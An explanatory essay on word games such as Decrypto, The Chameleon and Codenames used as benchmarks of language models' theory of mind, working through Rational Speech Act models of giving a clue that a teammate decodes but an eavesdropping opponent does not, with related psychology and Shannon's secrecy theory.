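# Word games that test whether language models can inform a teammate without informing an eavesdropper

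## How the games work and what they ask of a speaker

Decrypto, The Chameleon and Codenames are party games about word association. In each, a player says a word or short phrase that everyone hears, and the result depends on how each listener interprets it. In Decrypto and The Chameleon, one listener is an opponent trying to work out something the speaker's side knows, so the speaker needs a clue that helps one listener without helping the opponent. Researchers now give the same task to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

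These researchers mostly want to measure theory of mind, the ability to model what other agents know, believe, intend and can do. A classic psychological test of it is the Sally-Anne task, a short story in which one character moves an object while another is out of the room. The child taking the test has to say where the absent character will look for the object. Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, complain that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are variants of that story and give the model nobody to interact with. A word game provides other players, and it doesn't require the model to do arithmetic, map a room or keep track of a long document, which rules out some other explanations when a model plays badly.

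### One clue, two listeners

A speaker who wants their partner to think of "thunder" might give the clue "Zeus". The partner has a list of four words, "star", "jazz", "thunder" and "plane", and only "thunder" has much to do with a god who throws thunderbolts. The eavesdropper hears the same clue but has no list, so "Zeus" could just as easily mean Greece, a mountain, a king or a swan. The clue can be a familiar word because only the partner has the list to check it against.

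Each game has its own names for these roles:

| Game | Speaker | Partner | Eavesdropper | What the eavesdropper lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypto | encoder, or Alice | decoder, or Bob | interceptor, or Eve | the four keywords |
| The Chameleon | any player who knows the secret word | the other players who know it | the chameleon | the secret word |
| Codenames | codemaster | guesser | the other team overhears | nothing that the clue protects |

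### Decrypto

Lupu and colleagues use a three-player variant of Scorpion Masqué's board game Decrypto. The speaker and the partner share four keywords, numbered 1 to 4, which stay the same for the whole game. The eavesdropper never sees them. Each turn, the speaker draws a code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4, and gives three clues (Decrypto calls them hints), one for each digit's keyword, in order. The partner and the eavesdropper then guess the code separately. There are 24 possible codes, and none repeats within a game.

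A wrong guess by the partner counts as a miscommunication, and a right guess by the eavesdropper counts as an interception. The eavesdropper wins after two miscommunications or two interceptions, but not after one of each. The speaker and the partner win if they get through eight turns.

The speaker can use proper names and clues of several words. Each clue has to relate to the keyword's meaning, so rhymes and spelling tricks aren't allowed, and it has to rely on publicly available knowledge.

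In the example from Lupu and colleagues, the keywords are star (1), jazz (2), thunder (3) and plane (4). The code is 2-3-4, so the speaker has to hint at jazz, thunder and plane in that order. The clues are "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". For each possible clue, the speaker has to consider how it will be read by both the partner, who can see the four keywords, and the eavesdropper, who can't.

The turn is easy for the partner. "Bass" could be a fish, a singing voice or a guitar, but with four words to choose from, it is the instrument in a jazz band. "Zeus" goes with thunder and "takeoff" with plane. Star is left over, so the answer is 2-3-4. The clues only had to distinguish four words, which is much easier than conveying a word from scratch.

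The eavesdropper has three words and four blank slots. On the first turn, even if it correctly suspects that "Zeus" means thunder, it doesn't know which number thunder has. Every code is equally likely, so a guess is right one time in 24, or about 4% of the time.

That protection lasts one turn. Once both listeners have guessed, the players reveal the code, and the eavesdropper learns that "bass" went with 2, "Zeus" with 3 and "takeoff" with 4. Suppose the next code is 3-1-4 and the speaker says "lightning", "telescope", "pilot". Lightning fits with Zeus, so the first digit is probably 3. Pilot fits with takeoff, so the last is probably 4. That leaves 1 or 2 for "telescope", and since a telescope has little to do with a bass, the eavesdropper guesses 3-1-4 and intercepts the code on the second turn without knowing any of the keywords. Lupu and colleagues also use "lightning" and "Zeus" to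 show that a listener who has seen both under digit 3 can expect its keyword to involve storms or electricity without knowing the exact word.

A more careful speaker might have tried "Oklahoma City", "sheriff" and "geometry". The Oklahoma City Thunder play basketball, sheriffs wear a star, and a plane is a flat surface. These clues do not resemble the ones already on record, but the partner has to work harder to interpret them. Someone who does not follow basketball may be stuck on the first clue, and "geometry" could also suggest a star, which is a shape. The more the new clues differ from the old ones, the less the eavesdropper can infer from the record, but the partner may also find them harder to understand.

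The speaker's task gets harder as the game goes on. By the sixth turn the eavesdropper has fifteen old clues to work from, nearly four per keyword on average, and the speaker has used up the obvious senses of each word. The partner sees the same clues but has little use for them, having known the keywords from the start. A clue can therefore help the eavesdropper on later turns. A very literal clue on turn one does almost no harm at first, because the eavesdropper can only guess at random, but it stays in the record for the rest of the game.

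### The Chameleon

Unlike in Decrypto, the speaker in The Chameleon does not know which player is the eavesdropper. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) describes the game for three or more players, one of whom is secretly the chameleon. Everyone sees a category and the list of words in it, and everyone except the chameleon also knows which word on the list is the secret.

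The players take turns in random order, each saying one word after hearing the earlier ones. Then they vote on who the chameleon is. If they pick the wrong player, the chameleon wins. If they pick the chameleon, it gets one guess at the secret word and wins if the guess is right. Otherwise, the other players win.

Karabag and colleagues change the published game by leaving out the discussion before the vote and having everyone vote at once. They also count a win on the second chance as a full win, whereas the official scoring gives the chameleon fewer points for it. This scoring penalizes revealing clues more heavily, which matters when comparing models with people who learned the official rules.

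Suppose the category is animals, the list includes penguin, shark, parrot and camel, and the secret word is penguin. A player who says "tuxedo" shows that they know the word but also reveals it to the chameleon. "Alive" reveals nothing, but it makes the player look like they are bluffing. "Swims" is better because it fits both the penguin and the shark. If the next player says "feathers", that clue also seems safe because it fits the parrot, but only the penguin both swims and has feathers. The chameleon hears all the clues before guessing and may be able to identify the word by combining them.

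Clues serve a different purpose here than in Decrypto. The speaker's partners already know the secret, so the clue has to show them that the speaker knows it too. Karabag and colleagues point out that misdirection works poorly, because a word chosen to mislead the chameleon also makes the speaker look like the chameleon. The chameleon has to say something that blends in with the earlier words, which is hardest when it speaks first and there are none.

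### Codenames

AI researchers have studied Codenames, which Czech Games Edition published in 2015, since a 2019 competition for game-playing programs. In *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models*, Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval (2024) extended the software from that competition to cover the full game, in which a red team and a blue team each have a speaker and a partner.

There are 25 words on the table. The two speakers have a map showing which are red (9), blue (8) and neutral (7), and which one is the assassin. The partners see only the words. On each turn the speaker gives a one-word clue and the number of words it is meant to cover. The partner picks words one at a time and learns the identity of each after picking it. A wrong pick ends the turn. The partner must make at least one guess, may stop at any point after that, and may make at most one more guess than the number. (A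 clue number of zero, which players rarely use, lifts the limit.) A team wins when all its words have been found, and loses immediately if its partner picks the assassin.

Stephenson and colleagues' example board includes KNIFE, PLATE, SINK, LEMON and JAM. Suppose the first three belong to the speaker's team and JAM is the assassin. The clue "Kitchen, 3" covers all three, but it also fits JAM, and a partner who guesses JAM before SINK immediately loses the game. "Blade, 1" would be much safer but would identify only KNIFE.

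The danger in that example is that the speaker's own partner, who wants to help, may connect the clue to the wrong word. The opponents aren't trying to steal a secret, since the opposing speaker already has the map and the opposing partner gets little from the clue beyond a hint about which words to avoid. Stephenson and colleagues say that players must consider how a teammate will interpret them and, "to a lesser extent", how the other team will. Their software also keeps the competition's older version, which has a single team and no opponents. That version involves less strategy, but the speaker still has to foresee which words the partner will choose. Decrypto would hardly be a game without the eavesdropper, because the speaker could give the plainest clue every time.

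When a speaker's clues fail in Codenames, the speaker has usually misjudged one listener or taken too big a risk with that listener. In Decrypto and The Chameleon, the speaker may have misjudged the partner or the eavesdropper, or may have judged both correctly but failed to find a word that suits both. Codenames scores are therefore evidence of how well a model predicts a friendly listener's associations, but they provide very little evidence of whether it can keep a secret.

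### What people do when someone is listening

Psychologists studied this situation well before anyone tested language models on it. Fleming and Darley, in *Mixed Messages*, call it the multiple audience problem. The closest precedent for the games is *Concealing one's meaning from overhearers*, a 1987 paper by Herbert Clark and E. F. Schaefer. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) cite it as a study of partners trying to hide what they were referring to from people listening in. A university course guide, *Psychology 405 (Spring, 2014)*, lists the 1987 study's two conditions as concealment and indifference groups.

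In Clark and Schaefer's account, speakers inform a partner without informing an overhearer mainly by using a private key, a piece of knowledge that the speaker and partner share and the overhearer lacks. A key can be personal, such as an experience the two had together, or communal, such as something known to people like them. For example, "the place where we got caught in the rain" can identify a building to one friend and nobody else in the room.

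Decrypto's rules block personal keys, since clues must rest on public knowledge, so the keywords are the only private key the team is sure to have. Communal keys are still allowed when the eavesdropper is outside the community. Lupu and colleagues suggest that a newer language model could use one against an older model by hinting at "plane" with the name of a politician from a recent news story missing from the older model's training data.

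Repetition also has a different effect in the game than in ordinary talk. When two people repeatedly describe the same set of abstract figures to each other, their descriptions shrink into something close to names, which people who took no part in the conversation find hard to follow. In Decrypto, repetition helps the eavesdropper, who hears every clue and learns after each turn which digit it stood for.

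People are not especially good at holding back information, either. *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* describes an experiment by Wardlow Lane and colleagues in which speakers described a geometrical object to a listener, and both earned points if the listener picked the right one. Before each description, the speaker hid another object from the listener. The listener could earn extra points by guessing what it was, and the speaker had instructions to prevent this. On the critical trials, the hidden object differed from the target only in size. For example, a speaker might hide a large square and then have to describe a smaller one. The listener could see only one square, so "the square" would have been enough, but speakers were very likely to say "the small square", which revealed that a larger one was hidden.

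In *Can you keep a secret?*, Liersch and Wardlow Lane (2012) added a cash incentive and found that speakers were most likely to reveal the confidential information when they had both the incentive and an instruction to withhold it. The speakers in these experiments described shapes on the spur of the moment, whereas a Decrypto player has time to weigh one word against another, so the results do not predict how often people will leak in a word game. They are a reason not to assume that a human speaker would play perfectly.

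Speakers misjudge their partners as well. In an experiment by Keysar and Henly, reported in the student newspaper Chicago Maroon, speakers read sentences aloud and estimated that listeners understood the intended meaning 72% of the time. The true figure was 61%. Keysar and Henly then played the recordings to 37 other people who also knew the intended meanings, and this group guessed 56%. The speakers' overconfidence therefore seems to have come from being the one who spoke, not just from knowing the intended meaning.

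The listeners' confidence did not indicate whether they had understood, so the speakers in that experiment had little chance of finding out how unclear they were. A Decrypto speaker has a better chance, because the players reveal the code and both guesses at the end of every turn. By the second turn, the speaker knows whether the partner understood the first set of clues and what the eavesdropper guessed from them.

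## Working out the best clue for a partner and an eavesdropper

The speaker gets that feedback only after committing to a clue. Beforehand, the speaker has to weigh the partner's chance of getting each possible clue right against the eavesdropper's. In an appendix, Lupu and colleagues express this calculation with the Rational Speech Act model, a mathematical account of how people choose and interpret words. The basic model has one speaker who wants one listener to understand, and they add an eavesdropper.

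### The Rational Speech Act model

The philosopher Paul Grice treated talking as a kind of rational action. On this view, a listener works out what a speaker meant by asking why a sensible speaker would have picked those words. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, express this reasoning in probabilities. The speaker thinks about the listener, who thinks about the speaker, and this could go on forever, so the model starts with an imaginary listener who takes words at face value. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, describes this literal listener as a "dummy" component, which gives the calculation a starting point and isn't meant to represent real people.

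*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) works through an example with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and can say only one of the words "blue", "green", "square" and "circle".

The literal listener comes first. On hearing "blue", it rules out the green square and gives each of the two blue objects a 50% chance. On hearing "circle", it gives the blue circle a 100% chance, since that is the only circle.

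The speaker then scores each word by its utility, which is the logarithm of the chance that the literal listener picks the right object, minus any penalty for saying the word, such as one for its length. The speaker says each word with a probability proportional to exp(λ × utility), where λ (some papers write α) measures how rational the speaker is. At λ = 0 the speaker picks words at random, and as λ grows, the speaker comes to say only the best word. At λ = 1, if there are no penalties, the speaker uses each word in proportion to its chance of working. For the blue circle, "circle" works every time and "blue" half the time, so the speaker says "circle" two times in three. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally good, so the speaker says each half the time.

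Finally, a second listener reasons about that speaker. On hearing "blue", this listener considers that someone who meant the blue square would have said it half the time, and someone who meant the blue circle only a third of the time. If the objects were equally likely to begin with, this listener gives the blue square a 60% chance. The literal listener gave it only 50%, because it didn't consider that a speaker who meant the blue circle would more often have said "circle".

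The model predicts people's behavior fairly well in simple games like this one. Goodman and Frank describe experiments in which participants divided 100 dollars among the possible answers, and the average bets correlated strongly with the model's predictions. But most of the later work tests listeners, and Goodman and Frank say that the model captures what listeners assume about speakers. Speakers may be less rational than that, since there is evidence that people are egocentric and make mistakes when they talk. For Decrypto, the formula is therefore better read as a standard for good clue-giving than as a description of what a player does.

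### Adding the eavesdropper

In the Decrypto version, the speaker tries to convey a code, and the utterance is the full set of three clues. The literal listener knows the keywords, rules out every code that doesn't fit the clues, and treats the rest as equally likely. Lupu and colleagues give an example with the same keywords as before: star (1), jazz (2), thunder (3) and plane (4). The clues are "fusion", "Zeus" and "pilot". "Fusion" fits both star and jazz, because nuclear fusion powers stars and jazz fusion is a kind of music, so the literal listener treats 1-3-4 and 2-3-4 as equally likely.

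They then count the risk of interception against the clue:

utility = β × log P(partner right) + ε × log(1 − P(eavesdropper right))

P(partner right) here is the literal listener's chance of being right, used in place of the partner's so that the regress does not start again. Because the logarithm of 1 is zero and the logarithm of any smaller probability is negative, a perfect clue scores zero and every other clue scores less. The penalty also grows more steeply as failure becomes more certain. With ε at 1, raising the eavesdropper's chance from 10% to 20% lowers the score by about 0.12, while raising it from 80% to 90% lowers it by about 0.69.

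(When Lupu and colleagues first define the cost of interception, they have its sign backwards. They subtract a quantity that is already negative, which would reward the speaker for an interception. The formula above is the one they use from then on, and it is correct. Degen subtracts costs, whereas Goodman and Frank add them, and mixing the two conventions would produce exactly this slip.)

The weights β and ε run from 0 to 1. β is how much a miscommunication would hurt the team on this turn, and ε is how much an interception would. If the team reaches the eighth and last turn without an interception, ε is 0 and the speaker can ignore the eavesdropper, who needs two interceptions to win and can get only one. Similarly, β is 0 on the eighth turn if there has been no miscommunication. A team that reaches that turn with neither has already won, so its last three clues don't affect the result.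 After one interception, the next one ends the game, so ε should be at its highest. The weights for an ordinary turn in the middle of the game are a matter of judgement.

The formula has a significant gap because it treats each turn as a separate game. On the first turn, the eavesdropper can only guess at random, so the second term is the same for every clue and the plainest clue scores highest. A speaker who planned ahead would also count the harm that clue does on later turns, which the formula leaves out.

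### Why the partner has to think about the eavesdropper

The partner has the keywords and must match the speaker's clues to them. The speaker chooses clues based on what they expect the eavesdropper to guess, and a partner who knows this can sometimes settle an ambiguous clue.

Suppose the speaker in the "fusion", "Zeus", "pilot" example had given "sun" for star on an earlier turn. The eavesdropper will probably connect "fusion" with "sun" and guess that the first digit is 1. To use invented numbers, suppose the eavesdropper has a 70% chance of guessing 1-3-4 and a 10% chance of guessing 2-3-4. The clues then escape interception 30% of the time if the code is 1-3-4 and 90% of the time if it is 2-3-4. If both weights and λ are 1 and the speaker had equally good alternatives for either code, a careful speaker is three times as likely to give these clues for 2-3-4. The partner should therefore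 put 75% on 2-3-4, even though the clues fit both codes equally well.

Lupu and colleagues conclude that whenever ε is above zero, the partner has to model the speaker's model of the eavesdropper. The eavesdropper's actual guess matters for this inference only through the speaker's expectations. If the speaker didn't consider the eavesdropper, the partner's reasoning has no basis and may lead to the wrong code.

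The derivation leaves out a correction for the other clues available for each code, which affect how likely a speaker is to use a given set. In the example with the coloured shapes, this correction is the only reason the listener's probability rises from 50% to 60%. Including it changes the partner's exact probabilities but not the conclusion, since the speaker's view of the eavesdropper affects the alternatives too.

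A speaker could go one level further and choose "fusion" for jazz because the partner will reason this way, but that is risky with human partners. Goodman and Frank report that participants in several experiments did no better than chance when a game required more than the basic three layers, though about 15% of people in one more complex study showed signs of deeper reasoning.

All of this assumes that the speaker and partner agree on what words mean. A partner who has never heard of nuclear fusion won't see the ambiguity in the example and will answer 2-3-4, which is wrong if the speaker meant star. Lupu and colleagues say that in their experience of the game, such differences often cause miscommunications. Scontras and colleagues describe extensions of the model in which the listener is unsure of a word's meaning and infers it together with the speaker's message. Lupu and colleagues use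 a related version in which the partner considers several kinds of speaker, each with its own probability. This partner will more often misread a speaker whose cultural background seems unlikely.

### Three clues compared

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the trade-off. A speaker chooses between an obvious clue, a middling one and an obscure one. Both weights are 1. The last column shows how often a speaker with λ = 1 would use each clue.

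| Clue | Partner right | Eavesdropper right | Utility | How often chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 0.99 | 0.80 | −1.62 | 16% |
| Middling | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.46 | 52% |
| Obscure | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.97 | 31% |

For the middling clue, the sum is log 0.90 + log 0.70, or −0.11 − 0.36. When both weights are 1, adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the chances. If the partner and eavesdropper guess independently, there is a 0.90 × 0.70 = 63% chance that the partner gets the middling clue and the eavesdropper misses it. That chance is about 20% for the obvious clue and 38% for the obscure one, so the obvious clue is the worst of the three, even though the partner almost never misses it.

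A speaker with λ = 1 still gives one of the inferior clues nearly half the time. At λ = 5, the speaker gives the best clue, the middling one, 92% of the time.

Changing the weights can change which clue is best, but the change has to be quite large. With β at 1, the obvious clue becomes the best only when ε falls below about 0.08. With ε at 1, the obscure clue becomes the best when β falls below about 0.38.

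Now suppose the speaker has the partner right but the eavesdropper wrong. One speaker badly underrates the eavesdropper and puts the three interception chances at 5%, 3% and 1%. For this speaker the obvious clue seems to have a 94% chance of success and the middling one 87%, so the obvious clue wins. Another speaker believes the eavesdropper is nearly unbeatable and will succeed 99% of the time with any clue. The interception term is now −4.61 for all three clues. It cancels out of the comparison, only the partner's chances are left, and the obvious clue wins again. (At exactly 100%, every clue scores minus infinity and the formula can't rank them at all.)

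These two speakers have opposite beliefs and give the same clue. Most of the language models that Lupu and colleagues tested predicted an interception on nearly every turn, in line with the second belief. A speaker could also have good estimates but fail to use them, which is the same as setting ε to 0, and would give the obvious clue as well. An observer who sees only the clue can't tell which of the three happened.

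It can even be impossible to tell a speaker who considered an opponent from one who considered nobody. In *Robust Is Salient*, Huynh (2026) studied a task based on the board game Deception: Murder in Hong Kong. A speaker picks one option from a short menu to point a listener towards a hidden answer, while an adversary hears the signal and argues for the most plausible wrong answer. On all 108 test items, the best option against a sufficiently persuasive adversary was also the one that best described the answer. Telling seven language models about the adversary changed their choices on 30 to 77 of the items, but it was impossible to tell from those choices whether the models were taking the adversary into account or just moving towards the best description.

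Huynh's adversary already knows the answer and wants to mislead the listener, so a plain signal is a good defence. A Decrypto eavesdropper is trying to find the answer, so a plain signal is often the worst choice after the first turn. But Huynh's advice still applies. Before testing whether a speaker takes an opponent into account, researchers should check that doing so would change the clue. Here it changes the best clue to the middling one, but on the first turn the formula would pick the same clue either way.

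### Does the speaker need an exact picture of the eavesdropper?

In the same appendix, Lupu and colleagues make the stronger claim that a speaker maximises expected utility only with an exact model of the eavesdropper, meaning one that gives the true chance of interception for every possible clue. This is wrong for any speaker with a finite λ, because such a speaker sometimes picks a clue other than the one that seems best.

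Their argument sets the partner aside. They consider clues that the partner is certain to understand, or turns on which a miscommunication would not matter, so only the interception term remains, with ε at 1. The speaker uses each clue with a probability proportional to (1 − *believed* chance of interception) raised to the power λ. The utility the speaker actually gets depends on the *true* chances. After some algebra, the speaker's expected utility comes to

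(log Z − D − H) / λ

Z does not depend on the speaker's beliefs. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the speaker's choices are from those of a speaker with the same λ and exact beliefs, and is zero if the speaker's beliefs are exact. H is the entropy of the speaker's choices, which is high when the speaker spreads them evenly over many clues and low when one clue dominates.

The speaker's beliefs affect both D and H, and a belief that makes D a little worse can make H much better. Lupu and colleagues conclude that exact beliefs are best, but they base this on D.

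Two clues are enough to show it. Suppose the true chances of interception are 0.2 and 0.6, and λ is 1.

| Believed chances | Safer clue given | Interceptions | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.6 (exact) | 67% | 33% | −0.454 |
| 0 and 0.9 (exaggerated) | 91% | 24% | −0.286 |
| equal | 50% | 40% | −0.570 |
| 0.6 and 0.2 (reversed) | 33% | 47% | −0.685 |

The speaker with exact beliefs weights the safer clue at 0.8 and the riskier one at 0.4, and so gives the riskier clue a third of the time. The speaker who exaggerates weights them at 1 and 0.1 and gives the riskier clue only one time in eleven. In the formula, exaggerating raises D from 0 to 0.16 but lowers H from 0.64 to 0.30. The mistaken belief that the safer clue is perfectly safe helps because it makes up for the noise in the speaker's choices.

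Economists have found something similar. In *Perceiving Prospects Properly*, Steiner and Stewart (2016) show that when an agent processes information about its options with noise, perceiving them accurately on average leads it to overvalue whichever one it chooses, and the best perception is biased.

As λ grows without limit, the speaker always gives the clue it ranks highest, so an exact model achieves the highest possible utility, as does any other model that ranks the same clue first. A speaker with a poor model of the eavesdropper might put the eavesdropper's chances at 0.50 with one clue and 0.51 with another, and it would still give the safer clue every time. Lupu and colleagues are right that even a perfectly rational speaker can lose utility through a bad model of the eavesdropper, but this happens only if the errors change which clue ranks first.

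Once the partner is included in the calculation, the speaker has to rank clues by total utility, not just by how easy they are to intercept. The speaker who estimated 5%, 3% and 1% ranked the three clues correctly by risk but still chose the worst one, because the estimates were too low to outweigh the partner's preference for the obvious clue. A speaker who underestimates all three chances of interception by a factor of four would still choose the middling clue, but at a factor of eight would choose the obvious one.

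*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making? (2026)* describes a similar distinction in predictive models for robots, which are trained to predict accurately but are meant to support good decisions. It notes that a model can support strong control if it is accurate only where the task requires it. A Decrypto speaker needs accuracy when comparing closely matched clues. An error of thirty percentage points about a clue the speaker would never give is harmless, but a much smaller error can change the speaker's choice when two clues are nearly tied.

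## What separates partner from eavesdropper when both are the same model

Whether two clues are nearly tied depends on who hears them, and the evaluator chooses the listeners. These are mostly language models, and often the same model plays both partner and eavesdropper. This is inexpensive and keeps the comparison simple, but it removes one of the advantages a partner can have over an eavesdropper.

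A partner can have three. The partner may know the secret. The partner may associate words in the same way as the speaker, as two old friends or two copies of one model might. And the partner may have a record of earlier rounds with this speaker. In Decrypto the record is public and mainly helps the eavesdropper. Setting it aside, the choice of listeners determines what is left:

| Who plays the listeners | What separates them |
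|---|---|
| One model plays both | Only the partner knows the secret |
| The partner is a copy of the speaker, and the eavesdropper is a different model | The partner knows the secret and shares the speaker's associations |
| The partner is a human or a different model, and the eavesdropper is a copy of the speaker | The partner knows the secret, but the eavesdropper shares the speaker's associations |

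When one model plays both listeners, they draw on the same associations. If the partner can recognize fusion as a kind of jazz, so can the eavesdropper. The speaker can't use recent news or a shared hobby to reach only the partner, so the partner's only advantage is the secret.

Cryptographers deliberately make a similar assumption. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the whole system and lacks only the key, the setting that sender and receiver have agreed on. He called this pessimistic "and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, because users should expect the enemy to find out how their system works. An eavesdropper that is the same model as the partner is a strict opponent in the same sense. In their theory of The Chameleon, Karabag and colleagues also assume that the chameleon knows the other players' strategy. The real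 game has no stage for agreeing on a strategy, but they argue that copies of one model are in a similar position because they have the same knowledge and reasoning.

### How far one clue can favour the partner

Knowing the secret can't help a listener much with a single clue in The Chameleon. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) turns the game into a test in which one model plays both listeners. The eavesdropper sees the clue and a list of up to 12 words, and has to name the secret. The partner knows the secret, sees the clue mixed with five decoys that anyone could produce knowing only the category, and has to pick out the real clue. The calculation below illustrates this set-up with ideal listeners, and its numbers are not benchmark results.

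Let R be the chance that someone who knows the secret gives a particular clue, divided by the chance that someone who knows only the category gives it. Suppose the category is clothing and the secret is "hat". If players who know the secret say "rabbit" 3% of the time and players who know only the category say it 1% of the time, R is 3.

With K equally likely words, the eavesdropper starts by giving the secret a chance of 1/K. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the chance of the clue given the secret, and divides it by the overall chance of the clue. If players who don't know the secret hint as though they had picked a word from the list at random, that overall chance is the same as theirs, and the eavesdropper ends up with

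P(eavesdropper right) = R / K

The partner compares six clues, and each counts in proportion to its own ratio. The real clue has a ratio of R. A decoy has a ratio of 1 on average, since some decoys happen to suit the secret and others don't, so the five together count for about 5:

P(partner right) ≈ R / (R + 5)

Both formulas assume that listeners guess in proportion to what they believe. For K = 12 they give:

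| R | Eavesdropper names the secret | Partner picks out the clue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.545 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Going from R = 3 to R = 6 doubles the eavesdropper's chance but raises the partner's by less than half. The partner's lead is at most about 13 percentage points and disappears by R = 7. At R = 12 the clue could only have come from the secret, so the eavesdropper is certain, but a decoy can still mislead the partner by chance.

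The partner's formula slightly underestimates how often the partner is right, because decoys vary and the variation helps the partner. Suppose that each clue fits four of the 12 words and not the other eight. R is then 3, and the eavesdropper is still right a quarter of the time. But most decoys don't fit the secret, and the partner, who only has to choose among those that do, is right 46% of the time. If the two listeners guess independently, the best clues of this kind fit three words, and even a speaker who understands both listeners perfectly has only about a 37% chance that the partner is right and the eavesdropper wrong.

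Real listeners aren't ideal, so the speaker has more ways to inform the partner without informing the eavesdropper. Avsian and Heck give "rabbit" as an example of a good clue for "hat". A partner who knows that the secret is "hat" only has to check whether a rabbit has anything to do with a hat, and soon thinks of a magician. The eavesdropper has to go through a list of words without knowing which one has a hidden link to rabbits, and searching for a link is harder than recognising one. An ideal eavesdropper would have considered every possible link in advance, so it would find both equally easy.

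Human listeners find the partner's task easier. When Avsian and Heck gave people both tasks, individual partners were right 77.3% of the time and eavesdroppers 44.6%. Under the formulas above, eavesdropper accuracy of 44.6% implies an R of about 5.4, which predicts partner accuracy of only 52%.

Easier recognition probably explains part of the difference, but the decoys were also weak. In one example, the secret is "cocktail", the real clue is "combination", and the decoys are "potable", "drinkable", "alcohol", "beverage" and "drink". Someone who knew the secret would have little reason to say "drink", which fits everything on the list. If a player who knows the secret is only a fifth as likely to give each decoy as one who doesn't, the five decoys together count as one, and a clue with R = 3 gives the partner a 75% chance of picking out the real clue.

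An evaluator can therefore change how skilled a speaker appears without changing the speaker. For example, blander decoys help the partner, and an eavesdropper is more dangerous when it has time to reason through the whole list than when it has to answer at once.

### The first turn of Decrypto and the cost of the record

A clue in The Chameleon has to give evidence of the secret word it should hide. Shannon called secrecy perfect when intercepting a message doesn't change the enemy's probabilities. A Chameleon clue with perfect secrecy would have R = 1, and the partner, like the eavesdropper, could do no better than guess.

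Decrypto avoids this problem because teammates share keywords that serve as the key to the speaker's hidden code. With 24 possible codes, an eavesdropper who knows nothing needs log₂ 24, or about 4.6, bits of information to identify the right one, and the clues on the first turn provide none.

This holds even if the eavesdropper works out all four keywords, because four words can be numbered in 24 ways and each way gives a different code. Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as messages, and here there are 24 of each. So on this turn it makes no difference whether the eavesdropper is a copy of the partner.

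Then the players reveal the code, and the numbering is no longer a secret. An eavesdropper who had identified the keywords would now know the numbers of three of them, and the fourth by elimination. In practice the eavesdropper has only three old clues to compare with the new ones, but partial matches are worth a lot. If it can confidently match one new clue to its digit, only six codes remain and a guess is right about 17% of the time. If it can match two, only two codes remain, and the guess is right half the time. (The rule against repeating codes can improve these odds slightly.)

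Shannon showed that an enemy's uncertainty about the key never rises as the enemy intercepts more text, and usually shrinks until only one solution is left. About 30 letters are enough for an ordinary English message in which each letter stands for another. The Decrypto eavesdropper has an advantage over Shannon's enemy because it learns the true message after every turn.

The four keywords contain enough information to protect a whole game. Lupu and colleagues draw them from a list of 680 words, so there are about 212 billion ways to choose four in order, or 37.6 bits. Eight codes without repeats contain only 34.8 bits. If a team could agree beforehand on a cipher that turned keywords into meaningless clues, it could in principle keep every code perfectly secret. But the rules require clues to relate to the keywords' meaning, so clues for the same keyword tend to resemble each other, and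 the eavesdropper can use that resemblance.

### Players made of word vectors

Lupu and colleagues also built simple players that show how much a team can gain from associating words in the same way. These players use word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers, or vector, so that words people use in similar contexts have similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Some players use GloVe embeddings, trained on web pages, and others use Word2Vec embeddings, trained on Google News.

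The speaker chooses clues from a fixed list of 5,696 common nouns. For each digit in the code, it takes the nouns most similar to that digit's keyword, removes any that are closer to another keyword or that it has already used, and picks one of the rest at random. The partner matches each clue to the most similar keyword. If both use the same embedding, the speaker has already removed every clue the partner would misread, so the partner is always right and the team can lose only by interception.

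The eavesdropper doesn't have the keywords, so it averages the vectors of the old clues for each digit. It then assigns the new clues to digits in the way that gives the highest total similarity.

The number of nearest nouns the speaker draws from, here called the pool size, matters most. Lupu and colleagues call it K, but it is unrelated to the K words in The Chameleon. A small pool consists of close relatives of the keyword, which are easy for everyone to decode. A larger pool also includes more distant words, which are harder to intercept, but a partner with the same embedding still decodes them perfectly. Lupu and colleagues could therefore make these teams as strong as they liked by enlarging the pool.

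The main test of this used the language model Llama 3.1-70B as the eavesdropper, but the same trends appeared with every eavesdropper, including the embedding players. The team's strength therefore doesn't come only from the eavesdropper having different associations. The partner compares a clue with the keyword, while the eavesdropper has to compare it with other clues. For example, "engine" and "alarm" both go with "fire" but have little to do with each other.

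A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose every clue has the same similarity to its keyword, and that clues for one keyword are otherwise unrelated. The similarity between two clues is then the square of their similarity to the keyword:

| Clue to keyword | Clue to one old clue | Clue to the average of four old clues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The eavesdropper's signal is nearly as strong as the partner's when clues are close to their keywords, but starts at less than a third of it when they are distant. As old clues accumulate, their individual differences cancel out and their average moves towards the keyword, so an eavesdropper with an endless record would in effect have the keywords.

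When Lupu and colleagues pair two players with the same embedding, the speaker picks at random from the clues its partner will understand and never considers what the eavesdropper might guess. A speaker that also simulated the eavesdropper and chose the safest of those clues should do better with the same pool. Lupu and colleagues are therefore too generous in describing the pair as sharing perfect theory of mind and its score as an upper bound for other players. The pair already wins without simulating the eavesdropper, so a high score for a team of copies is not evidence that the speaker took the eavesdropper into account.

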